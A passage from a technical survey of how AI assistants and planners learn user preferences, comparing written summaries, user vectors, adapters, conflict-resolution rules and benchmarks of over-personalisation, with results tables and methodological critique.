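| Raw examples of the user's choices | No | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% |
| Summary from an untrained writer | No | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| POPI summary | No | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |
| Raw examples of the user's choices | Yes | 56.1% | 89.5% | 38.7% |
| POPI summary | Yes | 64.0% | 88.1% | 70.1% |

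On ELIX, training shortened the average summary from 536 tokens to 53 without a length penalty. It also made the content more specific. For a user with a child's level of knowledge, the trained writer recommended "child-centric language and simple definitions". Brevity alone does not explain the improvement, because the untrained writer's win rate stayed at 47.5% when the researchers told it to be brief.

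When Chen and colleagues trained the generator on AlignX, it identified the preferred response slightly more often with the raw data than with POPI's summaries on all four parts of the test. They suggest that the summary-writing model had learned to leave out details that the original generator couldn't use but the trained one could have.

Alternating between training the writer and training the generator did not solve this. In a test with smaller models, the summaries grew from about 220 tokens to about 2,050. When the original generator used these long summaries, its win rate was 17.0%, compared with 52.5% for summaries from two-stage training. The writer and generator had apparently adapted to each other so closely that the summaries were of little use to another model. This would be a problem for a developer who expects to replace the planner later.

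### Refining summaries without training

Training a summary writer takes a lot of data. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) introduce PROSE, which relies on better prompting of a ready-made model instead. It learns from a user's emails and summaries in much the same way as their earlier method, PREDICT, with up to five rounds of revision.

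An LLM judge rated how well new pieces of writing matched each preference, from −2 (clearly contradicts it) to +2 (clearly exhibits it). The averages across four models were:

| Information given to the model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.00 |
| Preferences inferred by CIPHER | 0.14 |
| Preferences inferred by PROSE | 1.07 |
| The user's writing samples | 1.37 |
| PROSE's preferences and the samples | 1.49 |
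| The true preferences | 1.83 |

Most of PROSE's advantage over a simpler version of itself came from the repeated revisions, and checking each preference against the user's other samples added little. Giving the models the user's raw samples worked better than PROSE on average, but PROSE did slightly better with GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models. The samples worked best for preferences about form, such as writing in the style of a tweet, while PROSE worked best for preferences about tone, such as being sharply critical.

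Giving the model both PROSE's descriptions and the user's writing samples usually worked better than giving it either alone. In a small test, 16 people preferred writing based on both to writing based on the samples alone 69.4% of the time. The descriptions need only about a tenth as many prompt tokens as the samples, but using both takes more tokens than using the samples alone.

### From choices and text to plans

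None of these tests of PROSE or the trained summary writers involves planning. AlignXplore+ was tested mainly on choosing between items or replies, and LinkedIn's summaries on predicting clicks and applications. POPI and PROSE were tested on text. A summary that helps a model pick a restaurant may not help it decide how many restaurants to visit in a day, or in what order.

The closest evidence comes from agents that carry out tasks on websites. *PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki et al., 2026) gave agents the browsing histories of 100 synthetic users. Some requests depended on a preference, such as finding a book in the user's usual genre, and others asked the agent to return to a particular page, such as a recipe from last Tuesday. The paper's own agent keeps records of individual browsing sessions and a description of the user's habits, both written by a prompted model. The table shows this agent's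 success rate with Gemini 3 Flash.

| Information available to the agent | Requests that depend on a preference | Requests for a past page |
|---|---|---|
| Session records and habits | 45.3% | 62.5% |
| Session records only | 37.5% | 56.8% |
| Habits only | 36.5% | 28.9% |
| Raw browsing history | 29.6% | 10.6% |

A description of habits is, unsurprisingly, a poor way to find something specific, such as a recipe the user viewed last Tuesday. But the session records also helped with preferences, perhaps because they showed the agent which sites the user visits and how they search them. The raw history did worst on both kinds of request, so organising the evidence helped, even though no single summary was enough.

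AlignXplore+'s reward could in principle be used to train summaries for planning. The options $p$ and $n$ could be two complete itineraries, one the user accepted and one they rejected. The main difficulty would be getting the data. People plan trips far less often than they click headlines, and a rejected itinerary with 20 stops may have only one bad stop.

Corrections could provide more detailed evidence of preferences. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) trains an agent to write notes after each session with a simulated user, and rewards notes that capture the preferences the user insisted on during the session. If a traveller said "no more than three museums a day", the agent would be rewarded for recording it even if the next choice was about a hotel.

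## Learning preferences as vectors or model weights

A user vector stores a person's preferences as numbers, so it can capture preferences that are hard to put into a written summary, such as how far someone will walk for a better view. Most methods that use one first learn a space from many users, in which each user is a point, and then only have to find the point for a new user. A few examples can be enough to do this because the system has already learned how people tend to differ. If one axis were temperature and another flavour, someone who chose iced tea over coffee would probably be on the cold side, and a second choice, between tea and water, would help place them on the flavour axis.

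### Variational preference learning

If half of the users want hot drinks and half want cold ones, an ordinary reward model will score the two about equally, which suits nobody. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a latent variable $z$, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that the system infers from the user's choices. Their method, VPL, trains two parts together. An encoder takes several comparisons $D_u$ made by one user and produces a probability distribution $q(z \mid D_u)$, which gives a best guess of the user's position and how uncertain it is. A reward model then scores each output for a user at position $z$. Training maximises

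$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(a \text{ beats } b \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The left-hand term rewards correct predictions of the user's choices, using the Bradley-Terry model with scores that depend on $z$. The right-hand term is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from a fixed bell curve $p(z)$. This penalty keeps the encoder from inferring more about a user than the comparisons support.

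Because the encoder outputs an uncertainty estimate, VPL can also choose which comparisons to ask about. In simulated control tasks, it performed as well with comparisons chosen this way as with twice as many random ones.

Poddar and colleagues tested the reward models on pairs of chatbot replies. Each simulated user always preferred the reply with the higher rating for one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. They removed pairs on which all users agreed, so a model with no information about the user would be right about half the time. With two types of user, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly and an ordinary reward model 49.8%. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

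The encoder needed just two to eight answers per user, but it only had to sort people into two or four types. Real preferences vary in many more ways, and the drop in performance from two types to four suggests that capturing them would be much harder.

### How LatentPersonal trains its encoder

VPL's vector changes the scores, so a developer still has to train a planner to act on them. LatentPersonal, the method in which Chen and colleagues place a user's vector inside a shared LoRA adapter, changes the language model itself. Each training step works as follows:

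1. The program picks a training user and samples two separate groups of their past exchanges: a support set of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, and a query set of four.
2. The original language model processes the support set, and the program averages the model's internal numbers into one list. From this list, a small encoder network estimates a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each coordinate of the user's vector $z_u$. The program draws $z_u$ from that distribution.
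3. The program inserts $z_u$ into the adapter and measures how well the adapted model predicts the responses in the query set.
4. It adjusts the encoder and the shared matrices $A$ and $B$ to reduce the loss.

The query set keeps the vector from recording only the topics of the support exchanges. If a user's support set is about pasta and their query set is about trains, the vector helps only if it stores something that applies to both, such as "likes short answers".

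The loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{adapt}} + \beta L_{\text{comp}}, \qquad L_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

$L_{\text{adapt}}$ is the prediction error on the query set, and $L_{\text{comp}}$ is the same kind of penalty as in VPL. For one coordinate, the penalty is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the values for a user about whom the encoder knows nothing. If the encoder sets $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the penalty is

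$$\tfrac{1}{2}(4 + 0.25 + 1.386 - 1) = 2.318$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, the value Chen and colleagues mostly used, this adds about 0.023 to the loss. The encoder therefore moves a user away from the centre only if doing so reduces the prediction error by more than that.

Averaging the support exchanges lets the encoder handle any number of them, but it discards their order. If someone asked for cold drinks all summer and has just switched to hot ones, the average does not show which preference is newer, so the system would have to drop the old examples.

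### A rank-2 example

The adapter's change to a weight matrix is $\Delta W_u = B\,\mathrm{diag}(z_u)\,A$. In a toy version, the input $x$ has two numbers: 1 if the user wants a drink, and 1 if they are having it with food. The three outputs are scores for iced tea, water and coffee. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

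The first column of $B$ raises the cold drinks and lowers coffee, so it acts as a temperature direction. The second raises the drinks with flavour and lowers water. Suppose a user who strongly prefers cold drinks and mildly prefers flavour has the vector $z_u = (3, 1)$. Then

$$\Delta W_u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

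For a drink with a sandwich, $x = (1, 1)$, and each score changes by the sum of its row: +5 for iced tea, +1 for water and −1 for coffee. A user who likes hot drinks with flavour might have the vector $(-1, 1)$. With the same $A$ and $B$, the changes are then +1, −3 and +3, so coffee gains most.

In a real model the directions have no names, and each probably mixes several kinds of preference.

At full size, LatentPersonal stores far fewer numbers per user than separate LoRA adapters do. In the earlier example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, each user's LoRA adapter needs 65,536 numbers. LatentPersonal stores that many once for everyone and only eight for each user. Because it uses the same vector in every layer, it would still need only eight numbers per user if a developer adapted 64 such matrices, while a per-user adapter would need about 4.2 million.

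The disadvantage is that eight numbers can only mix eight shared directions. If no mixture produces a habit like keeping fruit on the bed, more examples from that user will not help. This limit may not matter much for common preferences. Chen and colleagues mostly used rank 16 but got similar results with ranks from 4 to 64.

### What one example adds

Chen and colleagues tested LatentPersonal on users who were not in the training data. GPT-4.1-mini rated from 1 to 10 how well the content of each response fitted the user's preferences. The table shows average ratings with Llama 3.1 8B. "Prompt" means the model saw the user's examples in its prompt, and "Adapter" means the researchers trained LoRA weights on them.

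| Dataset | No user information | Prompt, 1 example | Adapter, 1 example | LatentPersonal, 1 example | Prompt, 8 examples | Adapter, 8 examples | LatentPersonal, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCUPID | 3.57 | 3.85 | 5.57 | 5.95 | 5.52 | 6.26 | 6.24 |
| PRISM | 4.18 | 4.11 | 4.05 | 4.28 | 5.84 | 5.23 | 5.79 |
| PersonaMem | 5.01 | 4.87 | 5.97 | 6.14 | 6.39 | 6.40 | 6.42 |
| PIR | 4.08 | 4.19 | 4.28 | 4.38 | 6.51 | 6.67 | 6.58 |

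With one example, LatentPersonal had the highest rating on all four datasets. Most of the 95% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 on either side of the average, so its lead over the adapter isn't convincing on any single dataset. But LatentPersonal also beat the adapter on all four datasets with a second language model, Qwen2.5 7B, so it probably has a small real advantage. On PRISM, which records real people's conversations and ratings, one example raised the rating by only 0.10 compared with having no user information.

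LatentPersonal's advantage was mostly gone with eight examples. With 16, putting the examples in Llama's prompt gave higher ratings than LatentPersonal on all three datasets tested, including 7.32 against 6.64 on PersonaMem. With Qwen, the two methods were rated about the same.

LatentPersonal's large gain on HiCUPID, from 3.57 to 5.95, may come partly from what one example reveals about a user and partly from training on other HiCUPID users, which taught the model what good answers in that dataset look like. A swapped-user test helps separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues kept each user's requests the same but replaced the user's vector with the vectors of five other users in turn, or with the average vector of the training users. They also trained a shared adapter with no user vectors.

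| What the model used on HiCUPID | Rating, 1 example | Rating, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own vector | 5.95 | 6.24 |
| The average vector | 5.64 | 5.63 |
| Another user's vector | 5.48 | 5.42 |
| A shared adapter with no vector | 5.38 | 5.38 |
| No adapter | 3.57 | 3.57 |

The average vector needs no information about the user, yet it provides 2.07 of the 2.38 points gained with one example, or 87%. Personalising the vector adds 0.31 points with one example and 0.61 with eight. Another user's vector performs worse than the average one, which is good evidence that the vectors encode individual preferences. It also means that a system that would match someone to the wrong vector would do better to use the average.

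Chen and colleagues also multiplied each vector by zero, and the rating fell back to 3.57. They present this as evidence that the user's vector matters. However, multiplying by zero makes $\Delta W_u$ zero, which removes the whole adapter, including everything it learned from other users, so the average vector is the better comparison.

LatentPersonal took 0.02 seconds to compute a vector from one example and 0.07 seconds from eight, while training an adapter took about 0.37 seconds. Writing the response took much longer than either, so the total times for a first response using one example were closer, at 0.92 seconds with LatentPersonal and 1.04 with the adapter. Putting the example in the prompt took 2.09 seconds. PPlug, a simpler method that gives the model a learned user vector as an extra input, took only 0.46 seconds but scored lower than LatentPersonal on all four datasets with one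 example.

All of these tests evaluate text responses, not plans. A vector that makes an answer shorter or more technical might not help a planner decide which shelf a cup belongs on or which job to do first.

### Vectors in planners

Researchers had used preference vectors for planning before LatentPersonal, though mostly without language models. *Transformers are Adaptable Task Planners* (Jain, Lin et al., 2022) trained a planner to load a simulated dishwasher. One part of the network turns a single demonstration into a preference embedding, a set of vectors that represents how the demonstrator loads dishes. Another part uses the embedding and the current scene to choose what to pick up next and where to put it.

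The training data covered seven preferences, such as which rack to load first and which dishes go in each rack. The main measure compares the number of dishes in each rack with an expert's result, and gives zero for following the wrong preference. The planner scored 0.62 out of 1 on preferences it had trained on and 0.54 on five new ones. An alternative network scored 0.34, even though the researchers specified which preference to follow.

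Changing the number of dishes hurt the planner's performance more. It had trained with six or seven dishes per rack, and its score fell to 0.34 with other numbers. With only three or four, it tended to close the dishwasher too early. It had learned part of the training situation along with the preference, much as the video models in Xu and colleagues' household tests seemed to learn features of the room.

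Jain and colleagues encode the whole sequence of actions, so the embedding can represent an order as well as a final arrangement. This is promising because order was the hardest kind of preference for the language models in those household tests. But the packing score does not measure order, so 0.54 does not show that the planner learned order preferences. In a small real-robot test with four dishes, the planner placed all four correctly in one scene and three in another, where the vision system misclassified a bowl as a plate.

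Shah describes LLM-Personalize (2024) as adapting a household robot's language model planner through self-training, in which the model learns from plans it has produced. The method changes the planner's weights for a single user context and does not represent users as points in a shared space, so a new user would presumably need another training run.

A different approach keeps the planner fixed and searches for the vector that suits the user. *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners* (Ng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion planner, which starts from random numbers and removes the noise step by step until a sequence of states and actions remains. During training, the planner also receives a vector computed from the rest of the sequence, so similar sequences get similar vectors. This training needs no information about anyone's preferences.

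To adapt to a user, the system starts with a random vector and shows the user pairs of movement sequences. It then adjusts the vector to fit the user's choices, keeping the planner's weights fixed. Ng and colleagues report that this method matched preferences more accurately than RLHF or LoRA with less data, including in tests with real people's choices. The result is encouraging because the vector controls a plan directly.

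The method assumes that a preference corresponds to a group of similar sequences. This is reasonable if a user likes the robot to move slowly, but it may not hold if the user cares only that the robot never carries a knife past a child, since two nearly identical movements can differ in that one respect.

### Vectors that choose written preferences

A system can also store preferences as text and use a vector only to decide which ones the model should see. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, call their version VARS. A small model reads the conversation and writes preference cards, each with a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra" and "show each step". For each new request, VARS finds possibly relevant cards and scores each card $m$:

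$$s(m) = s_0(m) + (\beta_L z_L + \beta_S z_S) \cdot v_m$$

Here $s_0(m)$ measures how relevant the card is to the request, and $v_m$ is a vector for the card. The long-term vector $z_L$ persists between conversations, while the short-term vector $z_S$ fades and starts each conversation at zero. The weights $\beta_L$ and $\beta_S$ control how much each vector counts. Both vectors move towards the cards VARS just used if the user replies "thanks", and away from them if the user replies "redo".

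Hao and colleagues tested VARS on maths and coding tasks with 60 simulated users, each of whom had 60 sessions of up to ten turns.

| Method | Tasks solved | Sessions that ran out of turns | Words and word pieces from the user, per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 194 |
| Written summaries of past sessions | 54.4% | 28.8% | 208 |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 233 |
| Preference cards without vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188 |

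VARS did not solve significantly more tasks than written summaries, but it ran out of turns less often and required less typing from the user. Both differences are statistically significant, though the first only barely.

Hao and colleagues attribute the much larger improvement over cards alone to the vectors, since the two systems are otherwise the same. This is difficult to accept because the long-term vectors had an average length of only 0.0033 after 60 sessions. If the card vectors have a length of about 1 and $\beta_L$ is not very large, the long-term vector can change a card's score by only a few thousandths, which would rarely change the order of the cards. The short-term vector may have more effect. In a smaller test of 150 sessions with GPT-4o-mini as the chat model, removing both vectors raised the number of sessions that ran out of turns from 16 to 21.

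The long-term vectors also poorly reflect how similar users' preferences are. The correlation between two users' overlap in preferences and the similarity of their vectors was 0.04, which is not statistically significant, although the quarter of pairs with the most overlap did have somewhat closer vectors than the quarter with the least. One reason may be that VARS builds its vector space from the meanings of the cards, not from how users differ.

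### Adapters for people or for contexts

A single user may have too little data to train their own adapter well. Alongside his main experiment on written profiles, Shah compared using one adapter for each of ten synthetic users with using three adapters, one each for work, family and health. A classifier chose among the three for each request. He measured the results with ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 1 how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer.

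| Adapters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.092 |
| One, trained on planning data in the right format | 0.109 |
| Ten, one per user | 0.279 |
| Three, one per life context | 0.306 |

The three context adapters did slightly better than the ten user adapters, even though the classifier chose the right one only 72% of the time. The difference of 0.027 is a little larger than the test's minimum detectable effect of 0.022, the smallest true difference it would detect 80% of the time. Shah suggests that people behave similarly enough within a context to make pooling their data worthwhile. This makes sense for work trips, where most people want to arrive on time, but perhaps less so for family meals.

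These figures measure only text similarity. "Book the 9:30 flight" and "Book the 7:30 flight" are worded almost identically, but one may break a rule about late departures. Shah calls the study exploratory for this reason and did not check whether the adapted models' plans met the users' constraints. At least for the ten personal adapters, training and testing also used the same users, so the result provides little evidence of how either approach would work for someone new.

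### Choosing between numbers and text

Vectors are most attractive when a system has many users but only one or two examples from a new user. They depend on training data from other people whose preferences vary in similar ways. Chen and colleagues trained a separate vector space for each dataset, so they do not show that a space learned from conversations would help with travel or housework. A written rule needs no data from other users, and one sentence is enough to convey even an unusual preference, such as "Keep fruit on the bed", to a planner that follows instructions well.

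Once someone has supplied eight or more examples, the advantage in quality is small or absent, and the main argument for vectors is efficiency. A vector takes up no space in the prompt, however many examples went into it. Training can take a lot of computation, though, so the saving depends on the number of users. In *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) learn each new preference in a small network outside the language model. For film reviews, this took 0.08 hours per preference, compared with 0.47 hours for LoRA, but the method first needed about three hours of shared training. On these figures, it would save time from about the eighth preference onwards. With a larger model, the shared training took 42 hours. Each preference was a general one, such as positive reviews, and came with tens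 of thousands of comparisons, far more than one person would provide.

A user cannot read a vector or an adapter the way they can read a rule, and could not safely edit one. Chen and colleagues found strong correlations between coordinates on PIR, so a single coordinate is unlikely to correspond to a single preference. A developer can still test the planner with the user's own vector and with the average vector, and use the average if the user's own does no better. VARS is easier to correct because it keeps preferences as text. The user could delete a bad card, but still could not see why the system favoured one card over another.

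Replacing the base model takes the most work with LatentPersonal and separate adapters, since both are tied to the model they were trained with. With LatentPersonal, a developer would have to retrain the shared parts on data from many users and then recompute every user's vector. Chen and colleagues used both Llama and Qwen but did not test whether vectors trained with one model work with the other. A developer can replace the chat model in VARS without changing the vectors, but replacing the embedding model, which converts the cards to numbers, would make the old vectors meaningless.

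Rules and summaries are easier to move to a new model than vectors are. A developer who chooses vectors should therefore keep the examples used to compute them, if the user agrees, so that the system can compute new vectors for a new model. The system cannot recover the examples from the old vectors.

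## Giving the representation to the planner when preferences conflict

A stored preference has no effect until the planner uses it. User vectors and adapters act inside the model, but a developer can use written preferences in several ways:

- Put all of them in the prompt. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe this as the usual design in current assistants, which add a fixed list of memories at the start of each conversation.
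- Retrieve only the preferences that resemble the request. This keeps the prompt short but may miss a preference that is worded differently.
- Generate several candidate plans, remove those that break a rule and score the rest.
- Use the preferences to control how the agent works, such as whether it searches old records or asks for confirmation before booking.

Two preferences may conflict whichever method the developer chooses. Someone might want to stay late with clients on work trips but also be home for dinner with their children, and the planner may have to account for both when choosing a single flight.

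### A rule for resolving conflicts

Shah's SimGuide stores a user's preferences in separate blocks for contexts such as work and family. Each block contains weighted priorities, a communication style and constraints. A plan may never break a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one for a stated reason. The planner also receives a ranking of the contexts and an instruction to use it to resolve conflicts.

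Shah defines the correct result formally. Let $\Pi_0$ be the set of plans that satisfy every hard constraint of every active context. Each context $k$ then scores a plan $\rho$ by adding the weights $w_i$ of the priorities it satisfies and subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ for each soft constraint it breaks:

$$U_k(\rho) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{satisfied}} w_i \;-\; \lambda \times (\text{soft constraints broken})$$

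The contexts apply their scores in rank order. The context at rank $r$ keeps only the plans it scores highest among those that remain:

$$\Pi_r = \underset{\rho \in \Pi_{r-1}}{\arg\max}\; U_{(r)}(\rho)$$

This is called a lexicographic rule because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same.

Suppose a consultant is flying home after a client meeting. The consultant ranks work above family and has a hard constraint against flights after 8 p.m.

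| Flight | Hard constraint | Work score | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 p.m. | Broken | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 6:00 p.m. | Met | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 3:00 p.m. | Met | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The rule removes the 9:30 flight, even though it has the best work score. The other two flights tie on work, so the consultant takes the 3:00 flight, which has the better family score.

Suppose the work score of the 6:00 flight rose to 0.81, perhaps because it leaves slightly more time with the client. Only that flight would then remain after comparing work scores, so the 3:00 flight would lose however high its family score was. With a weighted sum of the two scores, the 6:00 flight would win only if work counted more than 60 times as much as family, since it scores 0.01 higher on work and 0.60 lower on family.

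### Do people want a strict ranking?

A strict ranking that puts work above family would have a person miss dinner with their children for a hundredth of a point at work, and few people would make that trade. Strict rankings make sense for things a person would never trade, but hard constraints already cover those. For everything else, most people probably accept some trade-offs, like the traveller who would take a lower restaurant rating at less than half the price. Shah's users are all synthetic, so the study does not test whether real people do.

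The rule is less severe when scores are coarse. In SimGuide, a plan either satisfies a priority or does not, so a context with three priorities and no soft constraints can produce at most eight different scores, and ties should be fairly common. If the score included a finer measure, such as exact price, ties would be rare and the lower-ranked contexts would hardly ever matter.

A developer could allow a tolerance, so that the planner keeps every plan whose work score is within 0.05 of the best, then chooses the one with the highest family score. This would restore the 3:00 flight, but a new flight could change the planner's choice even if the planner doesn't choose that flight. Suppose the work scores are 0.84 for the 6:00 flight and 0.80 for the 3:00 flight. The planner keeps both and chooses the 3:00 for its higher family score. If the airline adds a 7:00 flight that scores 0.86 for work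 and 0.10 for family, the cutoff rises to 0.81 and removes the 3:00 flight. The planner then chooses the 6:00, which has a higher family score than the 7:00.

The formal rule also assumes that at least one plan satisfies every hard constraint. If the only remaining seat is on the 9:30 flight, the rule selects no plan, and the assistant should ask the user.

### What SimBench found

Shah tested SimGuide on SimBench, a set of 47 planning tasks for nine synthetic users. Each user has two to five context blocks, for a total of 28. The tasks involve calendars, research, travel and communication, and each specifies which contexts are active. A plan that suits one context may break the constraints of another.

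The experiment varied only the user information given to the planner. A flat profile contains the same preferences as the typed blocks but merges them. For retrieval, Shah generated 840 past decisions from the users' preferences and gave the planner the five most similar to each task, without saying which context they came from. GPT-4o then scored each plan from 0 to 1 on how well it satisfied the active contexts' constraints.

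| Information given to the planner | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.353 | 0.461 | 0.535 |
| Retrieved past decisions | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.810 |
| Typed blocks without the conflict rule | 0.501 | 0.722 | 0.887 |
| Flat profile without the conflict rule | 0.605 | 0.764 | 0.924 |
| Typed blocks with the conflict rule | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.954 |
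| Typed blocks with the rule and worked examples | 0.804 | 0.856 | 0.956 |

Typed blocks with the conflict rule beat retrieval by 0.210 on Llama, 0.205 on GPT-4o and 0.144 on Claude. This comparison favours the blocks, because the judge scored plans against the same written constraints that the blocks gave to the planner. With retrieval, the planner had to infer those constraints from five examples. The result shows that a planner does better with the user's rules than with a few of their past decisions, but a real system would first have to learn the rules.

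Removing the conflict rule from the typed blocks lowered the score by 0.209 on Llama, 0.106 on GPT-4o and 0.066 on Claude. To see whether the blocks themselves helped, Shah later added the rule to the flat profile. In a new set of runs with GPT-4o, the flat profile scored 0.765 without the rule and 0.788 with it, while typed blocks with the rule scored 0.793. On Claude, the flat profile with the rule scored 0.962, slightly above the typed blocks' 0.954. With the rule added, the flat profile did about as well as typed blocks on both models. Shah could not repeat the test on Llama because the provider had stopped offering the model in the same way.

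Shah advises always including a rule for resolving conflicts and treating typed blocks as optional. The evidence that typed blocks are optional is good, at least for these two models. The need for the rule is less certain in flat profiles, since adding it to one gained only 0.023 on GPT-4o, too little to distinguish from no effect on SimBench. Without the rule, typed blocks also scored lower than a flat profile on all three models. Perhaps dividing the preferences into blocks makes conflicts harder to resolve, and the rule mainly corrects this. Including the rule is still sensible because it takes only two lines of the prompt.

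These scores measure how well a plan satisfies constraints, so they do not show whether the planners followed the ranking. Shah does not report the separate measure of conflict resolution because only 12 tasks had a reference answer for it.

The worked examples show how a user applied a constraint in the past. One user's rule is to arrive before a 9:00 a.m. meeting, and in the example they chose a 6:40 arrival over an 8:35 one because an earlier delay had made them miss a meeting. Such examples raised Llama's score by 0.094, but the gains on GPT-4o and Claude were too small to confirm. Claude already had a perfect score on 35 of the 47 tasks, so it had little room to improve.

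The examples may be more useful with real users. Shah generated them from preferences the planner already had, whereas a person's actual decisions could reveal something new. However, 20 of the task descriptions included notes about how a planner that ignored the user would fail. When Shah removed these notes, the examples' benefit to GPT-4o on those tasks fell from 0.111 to 0.051.

### Learning when to use memory, tools and confirmation

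Some preferences concern how an agent works. One traveller may want it to look through past trips, check prices online and confirm before booking, while another wants a quick answer with no questions. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FABLE, a small program outside the language model that learns these preferences from feedback.

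FABLE chooses a combination of three things: which memory to consult, how to obtain missing information and how to respond. The full catalogue has five, six and six options, or 180 combinations. For each request, FABLE follows four steps:

1. It estimates properties of the request, such as how risky or ambiguous it is.
2. It removes every combination that permissions or mandatory rules forbid.
3. It scores the remaining combinations and picks the highest.
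4. It receives one rating, from −1 to 1, for the whole interaction and updates its estimate of the user's preferences.

The score of a combination $a$ for a request with properties $c$ is

$$\text{score}(a) = b(c,a) - \lambda\,\text{cost}(c,a) + \phi(c,a)^\top \tilde\theta$$

Here $b$ is a fixed default score, and the cost term includes delays and interruptions. The vector $\phi$ lists features of the combination, and $\tilde\theta$ holds the weights this user might give them. FABLE draws these weights at random from its current probability distribution (Thompson sampling), so it experiments more while it is uncertain. A random draw could outweigh even a large penalty, so FABLE removes forbidden combinations before scoring.

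Combinations share features, so a bad reaction to one clarifying question lowers the score of every other combination that includes a clarifying question. The user can also state preferences at the start, which later feedback can override.

In Jin and colleagues' sample settings, asking for confirmation on a risky request, such as a booking, has a default score of 0.20 and a cost of 0.08, for a total of 0.12 when $\lambda = 1$. Responding directly has a default score of −0.12 and no cost. If the other options are equal, FABLE will usually ask for confirmation until the learned weights favour a direct response by more than 0.24. If confirmation is mandatory, feedback cannot remove it.

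The main test used simulated customer service tasks, with 18 combinations and two kinds of user, one who wanted concise answers and one who wanted more explanation.

| Version | Match with preferred answer length | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without FABLE | 0.435 | 60.8% |
| FABLE without initial preferences | 0.553 | 58.3% |
| FABLE with initial preferences but no learning | 0.693 | 62.5% |
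| Full FABLE | 0.717 | 62.5% |

FABLE made answers much closer to the preferred length, but the small rise in task success could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the preferences supplied at the start, and learning from feedback added only 0.024.

A prompt might work as well for a preference this simple. In a separate test on maths problems with one synthetic user, putting the full profile in the prompt matched the user's preferences better than FABLE did (0.795 against 0.711). Part of the gap came from FABLE's cost penalty, since a version without it scored 0.784.

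FABLE was also inconsistent at choosing which memory to consult. In household tasks, it picked the right one of five memory options 18% of the time, about as often as random guessing would, while a version with only the fixed scores was right 34% of the time. In shopping tasks, FABLE was right 41% of the time and the fixed-score version 29%. FABLE's strict separation of permissions from preferences seems useful, but these tests give little reason to expect it would quickly learn a real user's working habits.

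### Preferences applied where they do not belong

An assistant over-personalises when, for example, it puts jokes and emojis in a letter to a court because it knows the user likes them. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured over-personalisation with ten user profiles and 39 formal situations, such as writing to a tax office or a bank. Human annotators decided which of each user's five preferences suited each message. For example, bold text might be fine in a letter about tax, but humour would not.

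The table shows how often models applied unsuitable and suitable preferences, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an instruction to use only preferences that fit the task.

| Model | Unsuitable, ordinary prompt | Unsuitable, with instruction | Suitable, ordinary prompt | Suitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
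| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Pro hardly distinguished between the two kinds. Yoon and colleagues rightly stress that the instruction does not solve the problem, but it removed most of the errors for two of the models while only slightly reducing their use of suitable preferences. Developers who put a list of preferences in the prompt should probably include such an instruction.

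An instruction may help less when the mismatch between preference and request is subtle. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. Models had to choose between ignoring such a preference, mentioning it alongside general suggestions, and basing the whole answer on it. When the right choice was to ignore it, people were correct 86% of the time and GPT-5 only 12%, even though the prompt told the model to judge whether the preference applied. Random guessing would have scored 33%, so GPT-5 was strongly biased toward using the preference.

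Retrieval reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) added four kinds of memory to chat models and found that scores for avoiding over-personalisation fell by 26.2% to 61.1%. Some fall was inevitable, because a model without memory has almost nothing to over-personalise with, so the differences between systems are more informative. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarises information about the user. The memory systems tended to return something even when nothing was relevant.

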